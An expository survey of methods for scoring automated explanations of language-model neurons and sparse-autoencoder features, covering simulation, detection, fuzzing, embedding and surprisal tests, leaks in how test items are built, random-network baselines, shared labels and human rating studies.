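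This selection made a large difference for one neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A candidate about "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, and another about stability and reliability scored 0.08. A third, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. All three are fluent, and a reader who hadn't seen the activations would probably prefer the first two. Choi and colleagues used this method to label all 458,752 neurons in the model's feed-forward layers, at about 4.6 cents per neuron.

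The researchers also compared the selected explanations with those of a human expert on 100 neurons. The automatic explanations averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. The expert was one of the paper's authors, could see the simulation score while revising, and tried about three descriptions per neuron. The fine-tuned simulator had been trained on explanations similar to the ones it was scoring, so they repeated the comparison with a larger Llama model that was prompted instead of fine-tuned. The automatic explanations still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34.

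The drop from 0.61 to 0.38 is more important than either lead because only the simulator changed, while the explanations and neurons stayed the same. A simulation score depends on both the explanation and the simulator, so scores from papers with different simulators aren't comparable. Choi and colleagues also warn that a simulator may learn links between wording and activations that no human reader would make, and give higher scores to explanations that people find less helpful.

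Their test set consisted of the 20 most strongly activating excerpts and five random ones, so it had the weakness of top-and-random sampling. The researchers noticed this when people working with the labels found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content, and concluded that they needed a metric based on precision.

### Detection and fuzzing

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) simplified the task instead of using a smaller model. Dictionary features are inactive on almost all text, so most of the variation in a feature is in whether it fires. The team therefore treated an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier that doesn't have to predict how strongly the feature fires. Most of its members work at EleutherAI, which had described early versions of the tests a few months earlier.

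In detection, the scorer (a language model) reads the explanation and five short excerpts in random order, and labels each excerpt 1 if it contains the concept described and 0 if it doesn't. Paulo and colleagues use 100 excerpts that activate the feature and 100 random ones that don't. They take ten activating excerpts from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so an explanation that covers only the strongest activations scores lower.

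Given only a feature's strongest activations, an explainer described it as "the concept of a buffer", which scored 0.74 on detection. An explanation written from the whole range of activations also mentioned cushions, the word "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.93. But the wider sample can also make the explanation worse. For a feature about food and leftovers, the explanation from the strongest activations scored 0.89, while the one from the whole range was a vague sentence about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, close to chance.

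Detection gives no information about where in the excerpt the feature fires. The explanations "the names of the parties in a court case" and "the letter v between two names" describe different tokens, but nearly every excerpt that fits one fits the other, so both would get about the same score.

Fuzzing addresses this by marking some tokens in an excerpt with double angle brackets. The scorer reads the explanation and the excerpt, and must say whether every marked token is an instance of the concept. In positive items, the marked tokens are those where the feature fires. To reject a negative item such as a court citation with "The" and "cited" marked, the scorer needs to know which tokens the explanation refers to. EleutherAI's early version made negatives of this kind by marking the wrong tokens in activating excerpts. Neuronpedia, a public website that stores labels and scores for dictionary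 features, instead marks random tokens in excerpts where the feature does not fire.

When the negatives are silent excerpts, a scorer can often reject them from their topic alone, as in detection, and the marks add little. Paulo and colleagues report that the explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer was shown either marked links or marked text that was not a link, whereas the simulator had to identify which parts of the link made the feature fire. Negatives with wrong marks may instead be too hard for the scorer. EleutherAI found that its scorer "utterly fails" to recognise them, even though the wrong tokens were random. Chen found that the position or number of the marks can also reveal the answer.

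### Embedding and surprisal

Two further tests need no yes-or-no answers. In embedding scoring, a small model turns the explanation and each excerpt into vectors, as a search engine does with a query and documents. The score is the AUC, which measures how well the similarity between the two vectors separates excerpts that activate the feature from those that don't. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and got similar scores from one with 7 billion.

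Surprisal scoring measures whether the explanation makes an excerpt easier to predict. For an excerpt *x* and explanation *z*, a language model computes log *p*(*x* | *z*) − log *p*(*x* | *z₀*), where *z₀* is the uninformative description "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation should raise the probability of activating excerpts more than that of non-activating ones, and the score is again an AUC.

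Both tests depend on an excerpt's general subject more than on particular tokens. One feature fires on "plus" in sentences about building costs, potato bread and comic books. Its explanation mentions conjunctions and "additional information", which was enough for a simulator to find the right token and score 0.73. The sentences have little in common with the explanation as a whole, and the embedding score was 0.43, below chance.

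The table gives the costs that Paulo and colleagues estimated in 2024 for scoring each feature on 100 excerpts. The scorer was Llama 3.1 70B, except for embedding. They give no figure for surprisal. Prices have changed since, but the cost ratios between methods depend mostly on the number of tokens.

| Test | What the model returns | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
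| Simulation, token by token | A value for each token | 496,900 | $18,700 |
| Simulation, all at once | A value for each token | 104,900 | $3,600 |
| Fuzzing | Yes or no for each marked excerpt | 19,600 | $676 |
| Detection | Yes or no for each excerpt | 17,000 | $588 |
| Embedding | A similarity for each excerpt | 4,000 | $50 |

All-at-once simulation gets every prediction from a single pass through the model. It requires the model's probabilities for tokens in the prompt, which providers of closed models don't reveal, so simulation with a closed model has to use the more expensive token-by-token version.

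### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues computed all five scores for 800 explanations of features in Gemma 2 9B. The rank correlations (Spearman) between them were:

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Simulation and fuzzing, which depend on particular tokens, agree well with each other. So do embedding and surprisal, which depend on the passage. Detection is closer to embedding and surprisal, and only fuzzing correlates strongly with both detection and simulation. Simulation and surprisal have a correlation of only 0.15, so ranking explanations by one barely predicts their ranking by the other. Human ratings of 81 of the explanations agreed best with fuzzing (0.69), then with simulation (0.60) and detection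 (0.59), and much less with embedding and surprisal.

A disagreement between two scores can help locate a fault in an explanation. For example, an explanation about formal or descriptive verbs that "link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer correctly classified "is needed" as a match when it was marked. Without marks, it could not identify which sentences activate the feature, since most English sentences contain such a verb. The explanation describes the right kind of token but too little of its context.

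As a chance baseline, explanations taken at random from other features had a median score of 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection. Real explanations of a trained SAE's features had medians of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Explanations for an untrained SAE with random weights reached 0.55 and 0.54, which suggests that the scores depend on structure in the dictionary and that a plausible sentence isn't enough to score well.

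Scores for individual features are much less dependable than these medians. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, 2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models, then rescored them after changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured stability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that every feature kept its score, and 0 that a feature's score on one run did not help predict its score on the next.

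| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Random draw of excerpts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |

The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B. van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable of the tests and advise against relying on fuzzing alone. If a fuzzing score changes when somebody paraphrases the explanation, the score depends on the explanation's wording. The last row is the most worrying because the excerpts are drawn at random. With simulation or detection, the ten best-explained features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random sets of ten would. The average score over all the features hardly changed, so readers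 would not see the problem in a paper that reported only averages.

This conflicts with Choi and colleagues' results. They scored 100 neurons on two separate sets of excerpts, and the two sets of scores correlated highly and differed by only 0.04 on average. The set-ups may explain the conflict. Choi and colleagues took the strongest excerpts from very large collections and used a fine-tuned simulator, whereas van der Ben and colleagues took theirs from 10,000 short texts and used Gemini Flash, a general-purpose language model, for all their scoring. A ranking of individual features probably needs checking on a second set of excerpts before anyone relies on it.

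### Neurons with several meanings

A single-sentence explanation fits poorly when a neuron responds to several unrelated things, so *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives each neuron a set of explanations. GPT-4o drafts long explanations from strongly activating excerpts, then splits them into single conditions of the form "This neuron activates when ...". An embedding model groups similar conditions, and the one nearest the centre of each group becomes a starting explanation. GPT-4o then rewrites each starting explanation for up to five rounds, producing eight versions per round. A fine-tuned simulator of the kind Choi and colleagues built predicts the neuron's activations from each version, and the version whose predictions correlate best with the actual activations is selected.

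Liu and colleagues tested 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models:

| Model | Explanations per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

Rewriting the explanations raises the simulation score by between 0.05 and 0.10 in every layer. Some gain was to be expected, because the rewritten versions were selected using the same score. The comparison also doesn't test whether splitting helps, since the explanations were already split both before and after rewriting. Split explanations are compared with single ones only in a set of side-by-side examples.

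In one of those examples, the single explanation of a neuron in Llama's fifth layer is that it fires on the names of certain American cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope replaces this with three explanations: the token "Rolla" in any context, towns known for particular institutions, and the name of any populated place in the world. The third includes most of the other two and predicts firing on "Paris" and "Delhi". Each explanation gets its own score, so a high average is possible even if the set as a whole predicts firing far too often. Scoring the set together, by counting a token as positive when any explanation fits it, would reveal the overprediction.

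The number of explanations is also a weak measure of how many meanings a neuron has. The method groups GPT-4o's sentences, not the neuron's activations, so an explainer that writes more varied sentences will seem to find more meanings.

### Labels written from a direction

All these explanations start from excerpts. The more recent *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model only the feature's direction. It inserts the direction into the internal activations of a Gemma 3 model while the model reads a fixed prompt, and trains the later layers to write the feature's Neuronpedia label. After training, the model can label new features without running any text through the network that the SAE was trained on.

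Meng and colleagues had a judge decide whether each new label agreed with the existing one, rather than scoring the labels by simulation, detection or fuzzing. Labels from their best model, with 27 billion parameters and 48,000 training examples, agreed on 52.3%, 80.5% and 56.1% of features in three test sets. Before training, the same model reached at most 2.5%, so it learned to read something from the direction. All three test sets contain only features whose existing labels had passed a quality filter, and the set with 80.5% contains only features from the start of the dictionary, which this type of SAE trains to carry the most important information. The figures for an unfiltered dictionary would probably be lower.

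Meng and colleagues acknowledge that matching an existing label doesn't show that a new label is correct, because the existing labels are also guesses from excerpts. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new label is "forever". The feature consistently activates most strongly on "forever", so the new label is better, but a strict judge could still count it as a failure.

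*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports both simulation scores and agreement with existing labels for a similar method. The trained model's labels for Llama-3.1-8B features averaged 0.451 on simulation, compared with 0.433 for the Neuronpedia labels for the same features, which served as the standard of correctness. The two scores can rank models differently. An explainer built on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.1 out of 100 for agreement with the existing labels and 0.427 on simulation, while one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 74.1 and 0.452. Transluce, the research organisation behind this work and that of Choi and colleagues, has released the simulator, so others could score such labels on the same scale.

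*SAEExplainer* trains its label-writing model on activations as well as on existing labels. The model writes several labels for a feature, another model writes texts to fit each one, and the label whose texts activate the feature most strongly becomes the preferred example. The rejected example is normally the best of the labels whose texts activate the feature clearly less, so the model learns from plausible labels that are nearly right. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a text about HTML buttons written to fit it gave an activation of zero. The trained model's label named the programming language Dart and its core library, and a text written to fit it activated the feature strongly.

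### Near-miss negatives

The explanation "coding syntax" might have scored well on detection, because the feature presumably fires on Dart code and random excerpts where it doesn't fire seldom contain any code. The score depends heavily on what those non-firing excerpts are about.

In the six-token example, adding tokens on which the citation unit is inactive can narrow or widen the gap between the right explanation and the wrong one, depending on the text they come from. Suppose the tester adds six such tokens. If they come from a recipe, both explanations correctly predict zero for all six, and the score of "citations of court cases" rises from 0.92 to 0.95 while that of "legal language" rises from 0.43 to 0.66. If they come from a tenancy agreement, "citations of court cases" still scores 0.95, but "legal language" predicts 6 for every new token and its score falls to 0.17.

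Detection has the same weakness. For EleutherAI's feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the overly broad explanation "the word stop" would get a perfect score if none of the random silent excerpts contained the word. If all the silent excerpts contained "stop" in other contexts, the scorer would mark every excerpt as activating and be right half the time, no better than chance. Paulo and colleagues note that random excerpts can't show whether a feature fires on a token in general or only in a particular context, and that larger dictionaries make this worse because their features are more specific.

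Near misses can come from excerpts that activate neighbouring features, as they do in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. Neighbours often fire together, so the tester must confirm that the original feature doesn't fire on these excerpts. EleutherAI's first attempt, which looked for neighbours with similar directions, didn't fully account for this, and the group left the results in an appendix. It also suggested editing activating excerpts. Testers could replace the active token with a synonym on which the feature doesn't fire, which would catch explanations that name only a topic, or change the words around the token, which would catch explanations that name only the token.

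The excerpts also need to be new to the model that writes the explanation. If it has already seen the near misses, it can add an exception for each one without finding the rule that separates them from the rest.

Near misses are rare in ordinary text, so scores on them are a poor estimate of how an explanation performs there. An explanation that fails on half of the near misses might be wrong about only one ordinary excerpt in a thousand. Near misses are more useful for improving explanations and for choosing between those that score about the same on random text. In 2023, Bills and colleagues raised their scores by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples to an explanation, running these through GPT-2, and revising the explanation to fit the resulting activations.

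## Scores that can be earned without reading the explanation

Whichever negatives a tester chooses, a program assembles the test by cutting excerpts out of longer texts, marking tokens in them and storing them in some order. In October 2026, Chen reported that these routine steps often reveal the answers. Chen scored explanation-free rules, which answer a test's questions from how the program built the items, without using the explanation or the words of the excerpts. If such a rule does well on a test, a high score on that test is weak evidence for the explanation.

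### The peak in the middle

A typical fuzzing test stored on Neuronpedia has 20 excerpts on which the feature fires and five on which it doesn't. Each excerpt is 17 tokens long, and the program cuts the activating ones so that the feature's strongest activation falls in the middle. In a random sample of 500 features from an SAE for GPT-2 small, Chen found the peak on the ninth token in 91.3% of activating excerpts.

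A simulator could score well without reading the explanation by predicting 1 for the ninth token of every excerpt and 0 for all the others. If a feature fired equally strongly on the ninth token of all 20 activating excerpts and nowhere else, this rule would make only five mistakes in 425 tokens, and its correlation with the true activations would be 0.89. Real features also fire on other tokens and with varying strength, but the rule's correlation still averages 0.732. Chen also ran two real simulators on 49 features with excerpts of this kind. The better one, Jev, averaged 0.478. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text.

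In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Answering yes whenever the ninth token is marked, without reading the explanation, gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models whose verdicts Neuronpedia stores averaged 0.838 on the same items (0.864 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.812 for Llama 3.1 70B).

The 0.979 score depends on reconstructed marks. Neuronpedia stores the excerpts and verdicts but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring program's code and had to infer which version had run. A wrong guess would change only the positions of the marks in the negatives. If those positions were random, about one negative in five would have a mark on the ninth token, and the rule would average 0.880. This is still above 0.838, but the rule would beat the stored scorer in only 523 of 1,001 runs.

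### Telltale marks on the negatives

Counting the marks works almost as well and doesn't depend on their positions. In an activating excerpt, the program marks the tokens that reach at least 30% of the excerpt's highest activation, which comes to 1.9 tokens on average. The number it marks in each negative is the average number of tokens with any activation in the activating excerpts, rounded up, which comes to 3.6. All the negatives for a feature therefore have the same number of marks, usually more than the activating excerpts have. Answering no whenever an excerpt has exactly that number scores 0.969.

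Moving the peak away from the centre doesn't remove this cue. Neuronpedia's newer tests for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token excerpts in which the peak can be anywhere. On these tests, the centre rule falls to 0.552, but the counting rule still reaches 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the stored scorers. This result covers only 12 features.

EleutherAI's current scoring software, delphi, has a different fault. It always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a negative, but only 4.3% of activating excerpts have a mark there. A rule that uses only the marks can reach a balanced accuracy of at most ½(1 + *TV*), where *TV*, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the share of activating excerpts and the share of negatives whose marks fall in any one set of patterns. The 25th token alone gives a gap of 1 − 0.043 = 0.957, so answering no whenever it is marked, and yes otherwise, scores ½(1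 + 0.957), or 0.978. If both kinds of excerpt had the same distribution of marks, *TV* would be zero and every such rule would score 0.5. Chen suggests doing this by giving each negative the mark positions of a random activating excerpt, but has not yet built such a test.

Chen found another leak in delphi, which uses the same random seed to draw excerpts for the explainer and for the test. As a result, the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test excerpts for every feature.

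### Top sequences first

OpenAI's published data for simulation scoring lists the five sequences that activate each neuron most strongly before all the others. Chen tried a rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first five sequences and 0 for every token after them. Across 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the rule scored 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulator, and it beat GPT-4 on 287 of the neurons. Chen chose the rule after looking at the data, so its lead is somewhat overstated. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the sequences, so it couldn't have exploited this weakness in the data.

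The rule uses no information about individual tokens. It still scores well because a correlation pooled over all tokens also increases when a predictor distinguishes active sequences from inactive ones.

### Splitting a pooled correlation

The pooled correlation *r* is the sum of a part earned within sequences and a part earned between them:

*r* = *r_w* √(1 − *η*²) √(1 − *η̂*²) + *r_b* *η* *η̂*

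In the first part, *r_w* is the correlation between true and predicted values after subtracting each sequence's mean from both. In the second, *r_b* is the correlation between the sequences' true and predicted means, weighted by sequence length. *η*² is the share of the variation in true activations that comes from differences between sequence means, and *η̂*² is the same share for the predictions.

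A small example uses the sentence "The tenant cited Street v Mountford" and six tokens from a recipe. On the sentence, the citation unit's true values are 0, 0, 0, 6, 10 and 8. Given the explanation "legal language", the simulator predicted 0, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6. The true and predicted values are all zero on the recipe. The true means are therefore 4 on the sentence and 0 on the recipe, and the predicted means are 5 and 0.

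The squared deviations of the true values add up to 152, of which 48 come from the difference between the two means, so *η* = √(48/152) = 0.56. For the predictions, the difference between the means accounts for 75 out of 105, so *η̂* = 0.85. Because there are only two sequences and both are ranked correctly, *r_b* is 1. The within-sequence correlation *r_w* is 0.43, the same score this explanation got on the sentence alone.

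| Explanation | Within sequences | Between sequences | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| citations of court cases | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| legal language | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

Most of the score for "legal language" comes from separating a sentence about law from a recipe. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in the sentence and 0 for every token in the recipe would score 0.56 with no explanation. This score is *η*, the highest that any predictor can get if it gives every token in a sequence the same value.

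On OpenAI's 400 neurons, *η* averages 0.288. GPT-4 and Jev both score below that with the same explanations, at 0.160 and 0.197. Of Jev's 0.037 lead, 0.027 comes from the part of the score between sequences and only 0.010 from the part within them, so the lead mostly reflects better judgment of which sequences are active rather than greater overall skill at simulation.

### Excerpts cut at random offsets

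To remove the position cue, Chen first joined stored excerpts into longer passages and measured the activations again. This only moved the peaks to the centres of the joined pieces. A rule that predicted activity at those centres scored 0.496, and Jev scored 0.476.

Cutting new excerpts from ordinary web text worked better. For each of 49 features, Chen took five 64-token excerpts in which the feature fires, placing its peak at a random position in each, and added five random excerpts. The centre rule's score dropped to 0.003. Even the best single position for all the features, picked afterwards, scored only 0.015.

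Jev averaged 0.331 on these excerpts with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, where each feature gets another's explanation. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from within sequences and only 0.045 from between them, so Jev scored mainly by picking out the right tokens. An open Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

The shuffled control shows whether a scorer's predictions depend on the explanation, and the explanation-free rule shows how much of the score was available without one. Chen treats a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items and falls to that rule's level or lower after shuffling. Jev meets this standard on the new excerpts. The Llama model is less convincing, because choosing the best position separately for each feature, using the true activations,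 scores 0.171, and the model beat that on only 25 of the 49 features.

On Neuronpedia's fuzzing items, even a scorer that ignored the cues and judged every excerpt from the explanation would have to score above 0.979 to meet this standard, so a failure there reflects the items more than the scorer.

Anyone repeating the experiment has to put the start-of-document marker before each text. Chen's activations for the stored excerpts had a median correlation with Neuronpedia's of 0.08 without the marker and 0.98 with it. GPT-2's activations are about 29 times larger at the first position than elsewhere, so if the marker is missing, the first real word occupies that position and most of the SAE's response goes to it.

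### Whether the cues changed any results

Jev's scores on the stored excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the new excerpts and 0.51 with the centre rule's scores. By the criterion Chen had set in advance, this counted as a confound but did not show that the cues put features in the wrong order. The test could have missed a moderate effect, because on artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, it detected harm to the ranking only once the position cue had a weight of about 0.6.

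Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the stored excerpts to 0.331 on the new ones, and the score fell for 44 of the 49 features. The new excerpts are also longer and include a larger share of random text, so the position cue may explain only part of the drop.

Chen also found no sign that the language models on Neuronpedia had followed the centre cue. Each of three scorers gave the correct answer on 14 or 15 of the 16 items where the cue and the correct answer disagree, but 16 items are too few to settle the question. It is even less clear whether the scorers followed the counting cue. They did somewhat better on features where the counting rule also did well, but that might be because features that fire sharply are easier for both.

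A model trained to predict activations can earn much of its score by learning how the excerpts were built, without using the explanation. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's stored excerpts and explanations, and it scored 0.526 on new features. A copy trained without explanations scored 0.438. On excerpts cut at random offsets, the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193, so most of what it had learned applied only to excerpts built in Neuronpedia's way.

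### Random networks

A score can depend on the explanation and still be weak evidence of what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with random weights. One version replaced every weight with noise that matched the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. Another kept the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomised the rest. A third used the models' own weights from before training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token produced a different vector every time.

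Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the fuzzing results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

Explanations of features from random networks can be correct. For example, one feature from an untrained Pythia fires on the word "papers", and its explanation names that word. An SAE can find a direction for the word because even a random network gives it similar activations each time. A high average score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found concepts the network learned in training.

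Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks that doesn't show up in the average score. They measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread grows in later layers, and some widely spread features also have good explanations. In random networks, most features stay tied to one or a few tokens, and the widely spread ones tend to score badly. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained network than in a random one.

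Paulo and colleagues' near-chance result for a random SAE is compatible with this, because their dictionary was random but their network was trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested an intermediate case. They trained SAEs on ordinary language models but kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. One version fixed the dictionary's directions, and another fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. A third let the directions move but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

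These baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, so a high score doesn't show that training found the right directions. The third version, which did as well as the full SAE, is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations would have a similarity close to zero.

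### Pipeline settings and architecture

Researchers often compare SAE designs by their average explanation scores. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from the design and how much from the scoring pipeline. They compared three SAE designs, four text collections, five random draws of excerpts, two explainer models and several wordings of each explanation. In each table cell, the first figure is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

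| Source of variation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 38%, 39% | 60%, 46% | 48%, 29% |
| Draw of excerpts | 50%, 47% | 20%, 17% | 11%, 8% |
| Explainer model | 5%, 5% | 11%, 9% | 11%, 6% |
| Wording of the explanation | 4%, 5% | 8%, 13% | 29%, 57% |
| SAE design | 2%, 3% | 1%, 15% | 0%, 0% |

The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for simulation on Pythia, 59% for the draw and under 7% for the design, but the order is the same. So if two papers used different pipelines, a higher score in one is no evidence that its SAE design is better. Even with the same pipeline, the result depended on the test. The largest difference between two designs on Pythia was a medium-sized gap in simulation scores, but the same two designs were level on fuzzing.

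In one case, five draws of excerpts led to almost identical explanations of the same feature, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The average simulation score on Pythia also varied, from 0.52 on one draw to −0.12 on another, although the paper describes mean scores as stable. Only the averages for detection and fuzzing stayed nearly constant.

Some of this variation is legitimate. One of the text collections is computer code, where a feature for legal terms should behave differently. But the ten highest-scoring features also differed between the Pile and C4, two collections of general text. The share of variation due to the draw is probably partly a result of the small tests. Each draw used ten activating excerpts, compared with 100 in Paulo and colleagues' work, and a larger sample would average out more of the noise.

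### Labels shared by many features

A label can predict when a feature fires without distinguishing it from the other features in the dictionary. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* counts how often this happens in a public set of 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, which experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features share a label with at least one other. They labelled 101 features "plural nouns".

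The paper also expresses the overlap in bits. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. A feature's label supplies 6.65 of those bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

Two features that have the same label and fire on the same test excerpts get the same detection score, however differently they behave elsewhere. A high score for "plural nouns" therefore doesn't justify a statement such as "the model uses its plural-noun feature to choose the verb", because dozens of features may fit that label. In their notes, the experts distinguish some of these features, such as one that fires in algebra and another that fires in several languages.

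Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the paper as testing whether one explanation also fits unrelated features, but the evidence consists only of repeated labels. Nobody measured how well a label predicts the other features that share it. Features that share a label are presumably related, and some may carry the same information at different layers of the model, in which case the shared label is accurate. The labels average about three words, and people wrote all of them. The paper predicts that longer machine-written explanations would collide at least as often, but it did not test any.

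The paper proposes two remedies. One is to divide each detection score by the number of features with the same label. If 101 features were labeled "plural nouns", this would cut a score of 0.95 to less than 0.01, even if the label were correct for all of them. It would also be easy to evade, since changing one label to "nouns in the plural" would restore that feature's full score. The other remedy is to test each explanation against features that fire on nearly the same texts. Rewording a label wouldn't evade this test, but the paper doesn't report any results from it.

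## Human raters and the model judges that replace them

In detection and simulation, a language model reads an explanation and checks it against examples, as a person could. Human rating is the older method, and researchers still use it to validate automatic scores. What a rating measures depends on which examples the raters see, and a model judge that agrees with the raters misses the same problems they do.

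### Ratings of the strongest activations

In the usual study, paid online raters see an explanation of a unit and the inputs that activate the unit most, and say which of those inputs the explanation fits. The score is the share of inputs they say it fits.

Oikarinen and colleagues show that this score measures only recall. Raters see only inputs on which the unit fires, so the score is the share of those inputs that the explanation covers. A broader explanation can't score lower than a narrower one, because it fits everything the narrower one fits. For the unit that fires on pets, raters would see only the two dogs and the cat, so "pets" and "animals" would both score 1. They would never see the bear, the monkey or the flamingo, which would distinguish the two explanations.

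Raters who can score an explanation out of five might give "animals" a lower score for being vague. But they would be guessing, because nothing they have seen shows whether the unit fires on bears. If it did, "animals" would be the better explanation.

### One neuron on several datasets

The strongest activations also depend on which texts the researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activate individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and its top sentences from novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Across four datasets, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns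 per neuron.

Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the top-example sets for randomly chosen directions, so a clear pattern in the top examples is poor evidence that a unit has a meaning of its own.

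BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's embedding space, so the top sentences form a different cluster for each one. The annotators also added some noise, with one finding 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

A rater who saw the Quora sentences would probably accept "questions about the meaning of a song" for all of them, giving the explanation perfect recall. On Wikipedia, the same explanation would score close to zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore advise testing on several datasets. Merging the datasets first would often not be enough. In 62% of their comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of the ten strongest activations didn't overlap, so a merged top ten would come entirely from one dataset.

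*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because each set of top examples comes from at least two parts of the Pile, a varied text collection. It also studies neurons that predict one particular next token, which probably behave more consistently than most. The illusion may be weaker for dictionary features too, but Bolukbasi and colleagues tested only neurons and random directions in one model, BERT. They found some directions along which a given word becomes steadily more common in all four datasets, so these directions have a stable meaning.

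### Showing raters more than the top

One remedy is to sample from the whole range of activations. In 2023, a team that had trained SAEs on a one-layer language model divided each unit's range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. A member of the team, working blind, formed a hypothesis about each unit and scored it on a rubric that covered confidence in the hypothesis, its specificity, and its fit with both the examples and the unit's effect on the next token. The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and dictionary features. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

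Strong activations fit the hypotheses better than weak ones did, which a study of only the top examples could not have shown. But the same person wrote the hypotheses and gave all the scores. The scores indicate how easy the units are to explain, not whether someone else's explanation is right.

Another design replaces opinions with a task that has a correct answer. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), online participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. They then chose which of two new images activates the unit more. The study covered 767 units in nine image models and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed its quality checks.

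Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time when the two new images came from the extremes of the unit's range, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell sharply in a harder version where the stronger image came from the 99th percentile, even though that image still activated the unit more than almost all others. Units that were easy to interpret in the first version often did not stay easy in the second, so understanding a unit's top examples is a poor guide to understanding its ordinary behaviour.

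Zimmermann and colleagues did not test written explanations, but their design would work with a sentence in place of the reference images. Raters could still pass the easy version with an explanation that is too broad. For example, someone who believed the pet unit detects animals would correctly choose a spaniel over a teapot.

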